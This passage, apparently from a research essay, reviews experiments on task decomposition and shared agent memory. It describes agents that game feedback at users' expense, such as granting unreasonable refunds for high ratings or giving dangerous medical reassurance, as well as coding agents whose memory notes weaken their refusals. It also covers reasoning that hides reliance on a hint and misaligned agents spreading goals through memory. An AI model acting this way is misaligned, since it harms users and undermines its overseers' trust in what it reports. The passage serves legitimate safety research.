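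One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step. Reading the problem and the earlier attempts sometimes took a whole ten-minute turn. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a job that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Some players labelled their notes so others could tell what to skip, and some spent their turns tidying up.

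The longest chain had 41 players and failed. One line of the program recorded the first digit of a number wrongly, and the mistake stayed in the workspace until the last player finished. Everyone wanted the right answer, but ten minutes was too short to understand the problem and check the code as well.

Ought also tried trees in seven one-hour sessions, where groups of seven to ten people split up questions and answered the pieces, usually with 90 seconds for each workspace. Most of the questions were reading-comprehension exercises from the SAT, a US college admissions test. A question that one person could answer in 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few. Ought was confident that the groups could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. It came to prefer limits on how much text people could read and write over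 the 90-second limit, which made them frantic.

In a separate test, Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, used a question-answering system that saved people's actions and reused them. After people had worked through two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, the system could evaluate every other expression without them, including some that would run forever. It had learned general steps from the examples, much as workers who know the rules of a universal machine can run programs they have never seen. The people had seen only two harmless examples and could not have predicted from them what later programs would do.

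In a later experiment, people judged arguments instead of producing answers. Ought (2020) had experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and make true and false claims about them. The experts supported each claim with smaller claims and quotations, and other experts added quotations against them. Each judge saw only one step, and a claim passed only if all its steps did. The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgments.

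Judges who saw only the main claims did no better than chance. When they saw the steps of the larger arguments, they accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data, to exclude false claims. Under two other rules, only 60% of the accepted claims were true.

When judges wrongly accepted a claim, it was usually because they failed to notice that evidence was missing. For example, one claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations from a review called the characters "kids" and "brats". The rest of the review made clear that they were older, but no short quotation showed this. A judge with the whole review might have seen the problem.

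### One context or many

Language models allow a closer comparison, because researchers can give the same model the same question with and without isolation. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen et al., 2023) compared three ways of answering 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections, using a model with the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3.

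In the first method, called chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in one text. In another, it writes sub-questions and answers them, still in one text. In factored decomposition, separate calls to the model answer the sub-questions without seeing the original question or each other's work, much as in weak HCH. The researchers wanted to know how faithful the written reasoning was, meaning how well it reflected the way the model reached its answer.

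| Measure | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one context | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher means the answer depends on more of it) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed when researchers put a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Fall in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

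Answering each sub-question in a separate context reduced the effect of the wrong suggestion by more than half. A call whose prompt omits the suggestion can't follow it, although the calls that write the sub-questions and combine the answers still may. Accuracy fell furthest when the model answered all the sub-questions in one context, so sub-questions alone did not help. With a subtler bias, in which the correct choice in every worked example was "A", the three methods hardly differed.

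The figures for inserted mistakes are less reassuring for a tree. Radhakrishnan and colleagues count it as a good sign when a mistake changes the answer, because it shows that the model is using its stated reasoning, but it also means that one wrong sub-answer is more likely to spoil the result. Isolation keeps the mistake out of other branches, but the parent still passes it on, as worker 2 did with worker 5's 15,067.

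The study covered only one model. Isolation lowered accuracy by about four percentage points compared with chain of thought. Sometimes the model wrote a sub-question that made no sense on its own, got no answer, and repeated it.

Later work suggests that long, continuous reasoning still has the problems that led to this study. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that models trained to reason mention their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models reasoned more briefly about a problem when it came with a second problem or after a long extract from Shakespeare than when it appeared alone. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) argues that interference builds up in one long context, but that splitting a task too finely wastes effort on summarising and passing on the state of the work.

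A compromise is to let later workers question earlier ones, as in Christiano's strong HCH. *A Training-free LLM Framework with Interaction between Contextually Related Subtasks* (2025) tested this with GPT-4o mini on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. When later subtasks were given an overview of each earlier one, 3.4% of their 89 exchanges failed, compared with 14.4% of 180 when they were given only its goal. This suggests that a pointer to an earlier worker is much more useful with a good description of what that worker did.

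Isolation can work very well when each step requires little information. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. Their system solved it with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) required moves without a mistake. Each call to the model handled one move and saw only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position. For each move, the system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

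Suppose each answer is right with probability *p* and the votes are independent. If only one wrong answer competes with the right one, and the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, the chance of getting all *s* steps right is

(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

If *p* is 99.9%, the chance of finishing this puzzle is practically zero with *k* = 1, about 35% with *k* = 2, and 99.9% with *k* = 3.

The researchers supplied the strategy, and the position of the disks contained everything else the next call needed. Few research problems are like that. The mistakes were also nearly independent, and a shared store could make them less so. In two runs over 10,000 randomly chosen moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. Even so, one move in the full puzzle needed 18 rounds of voting. The main difference from the relay is probably that the system checked every move before building on it.

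### Keeping the input outside the model

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that resembles strong HCH more closely. The system stores the input as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only the input's length, its beginning and a way to access the rest. The model writes code to search the text or cut it into pieces, and the code can call a model on each piece, thousands of times if necessary. The answers are stored in new variables. The main model receives only a short preview of what its code prints.

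The variables work like pointers, since the main model can handle text without reading it. Its code can even pass one sub-call's answer to another without the main model seeing it. Pointers allow the same narrow kind of sharing in Christiano's version of strong HCH.

However, a sub-call ends when it returns an answer, so nobody can resume it. A recursive sub-call starts a new session and can't read or write its parent's variables. The main model also keeps a history of its own code, so it isn't as short-lived as an HCH worker. The system is therefore roughly weak HCH with pointers and a private workspace for each recursive worker, but no shared memory like Zhu's. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a design even closer to weak HCH. In that design, each call sees only its own context and returns only an answer.

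Zhang and colleagues tested their system with GPT-5 as the main model and GPT-5 mini for the sub-calls. In one test, the questions required evidence from 1,000 documents totaling 6 to 11 million tokens (words or parts of words), far more than GPT-5 could read at once. The system scored 91.3% and cost an average of $0.99 per question. In another test, the answers depended on nearly every pair of entries in a list. GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100, while the system scored 58.0 with one level of sub-calls and 76.0 with three.

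Much of the benefit on the document questions came from keeping the text outside the model, since a version with no sub-calls scored 88.0%. Adding levels could also lower scores. With Qwen3-Coder, the score on questions about code fell from 66.0 without sub-calls to 44.0 with three levels. The researchers attribute such declines to programming errors, which recur in the sub-calls. They measured performance and cost but not safety, and say the best ways to build guardrails for these systems remain highly underexplored.

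### Agents that learn from their own notes

Memory that nobody has tampered with can still make an agent less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied a coding agent that used the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through a set of software bugs three times and wrote down strategies it had learned. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code, both with and without access to those notes.

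The model refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes and 54.4% with them, and the success rate of the harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. A reminder to treat the notes as references and decide independently raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. The comparison does not separate the effect of the notes' content from the effect of adding text, which can also change a model's reasoning.

The researchers also wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance in which an agent had a record of its past actions and the feedback on them. Across seven models, the agents chose what had worked before at the expense of the user or someone else in 71.8% of cases on average. They never did so without the record. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro told someone with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply, because reassuring people had worked well before. The reminder reduced the average to 51.4%.

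Such a habit can appear suddenly. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent behaved consistently for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds lead to good ratings, and its safety collapsed at round 60. The company wanted good service, but the agent began to pursue high ratings, which had previously accompanied good service. This is a simple version of how a user's interests can drop out of a series of innocent questions, except that the simulation supplied the rating that misled the agent.

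A false note can also make an agent less capable. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) studied agents that explored a simulated world and kept notes on what they learned. One wrote that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. When the researchers deleted this belief from its notes, it built significantly taller towers. Different agents had recorded different false beliefs, and some had recorded none, so the researchers suggest letting agents share what they find. Sharing could help if the agents could tell good notes from bad ones.

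### False entries in a shared store

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* tested what happens when agents share true and false claims. In each scenario, six agents read different fictional sources over six rounds and wrote claims to a common store. A reader then answered a question using only the store. The researchers ran 100 scenarios with each of four models (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5). Some sources contained falsehoods, but no agent tried to deceive the others.

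When the store contained one false claim and no competing true one, every model repeated the false claim in 97% to 99% of its answers. The models had nothing to check the claim against, and an HCH worker who looks up an unfamiliar result may be in the same position.

A competing true claim helped a lot, and only 15% of answers then gave the false value alone. But many others gave both values, so the false one still appeared in 60% of Qwen's answers and 16% of Claude's. When there were three or more false claims beside one true claim, the share of answers giving only the false value rose to 42%. All these competing claims came from one type of scenario, so the protection may differ in other scenarios.

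The researchers also let the agents write to the store but not read it. With Claude Opus 5, the agents made about three-quarters fewer claims, but false entries fell only from 28 to 27. So reading the store had produced much more agreement but few new falsehoods. The agreement could still do harm if a system accepts claims because several agents repeat them, but the researchers did not test such a system with reading switched off.

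None of these falsehoods came from an attacker. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* warns that a defence designed to stop attackers does not limit contamination that arises without them.

Entries can pass on habits as well as facts. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) stored examples of work by agents whose evaluator preferred longer answers. Later agents that used the store showed the same preference, even when the stored material had been perfectly summarised. Liu could detect the effect when as little as 20% of the material was biased. A bias towards authority did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs, so being in the store is not enough to make a pattern spread. The worry about entries that workers keep copying may therefore apply to only some kinds of entry.

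A few studies compare ways of connecting agents or trace how a falsehood spreads between them. *Always-On Agents* cites 2024 research reporting that harmful instructions spread more readily through shared memory than through separate memories. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) studies agents that publish articles on a shared web. An honest agent that believes an invented claim can write an article supporting it, which another agent may later find and take as evidence. The paper also cites an experiment in which honest agents kept believing false testimony after the agent that invented it had left.

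Some models recover from such influence better than others. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) exposed 13 models to groups that promoted false memories. GPT-5's answers moved towards the false version at a rate of 31% in the short term and 1.7% in the long term. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen3 models were more likely to keep the false memories. Better models might therefore correct more of what they read, at least when they have some other reason to doubt it. But Claude Opus 5, which is much newer than any of these models, still repeated almost every false entry that had no competing entry.

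### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tests whether an optimizer for a goal that nobody chose can arise in a store kept by well-meaning, careful workers. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) examines a closely related question, whether a misaligned agent can use persistent memory to get a later, independent agent to act on its goal. But the first agent already has the goal, so the experiment can only show how such a goal might spread.

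The evidence shows parts of the other routes to unaligned optimization. The customer-service agent adopted a standard that the company had not chosen, and Liu's agents inherited a preference from other agents' work. Neither study shows an agent or a store searching for new ways to satisfy such a standard, which would make it an optimizer. Without that search, a rule that favours refunds can still do damage, but it has no way to prevent people from deleting it.

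A direct test would need honest workers who check one another, and a store that starts without false entries or bad instructions. The questions would need to be hard enough that workers adopt procedures none of them fully understands. Researchers could then change the task so that a stored procedure could no longer both help the user and stay in use, and observe which outcome it promoted. They would also need to run the same workers without a shared store, because an isolated tree can contain an optimizer too.

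Such a test might need many more rounds than the six in the shared-memory benchmark, because a small advantage in how often workers copy an entry can take dozens of rounds to show. Even if researchers found no optimizer after hundreds of rounds, one might still appear when workers face harder questions.
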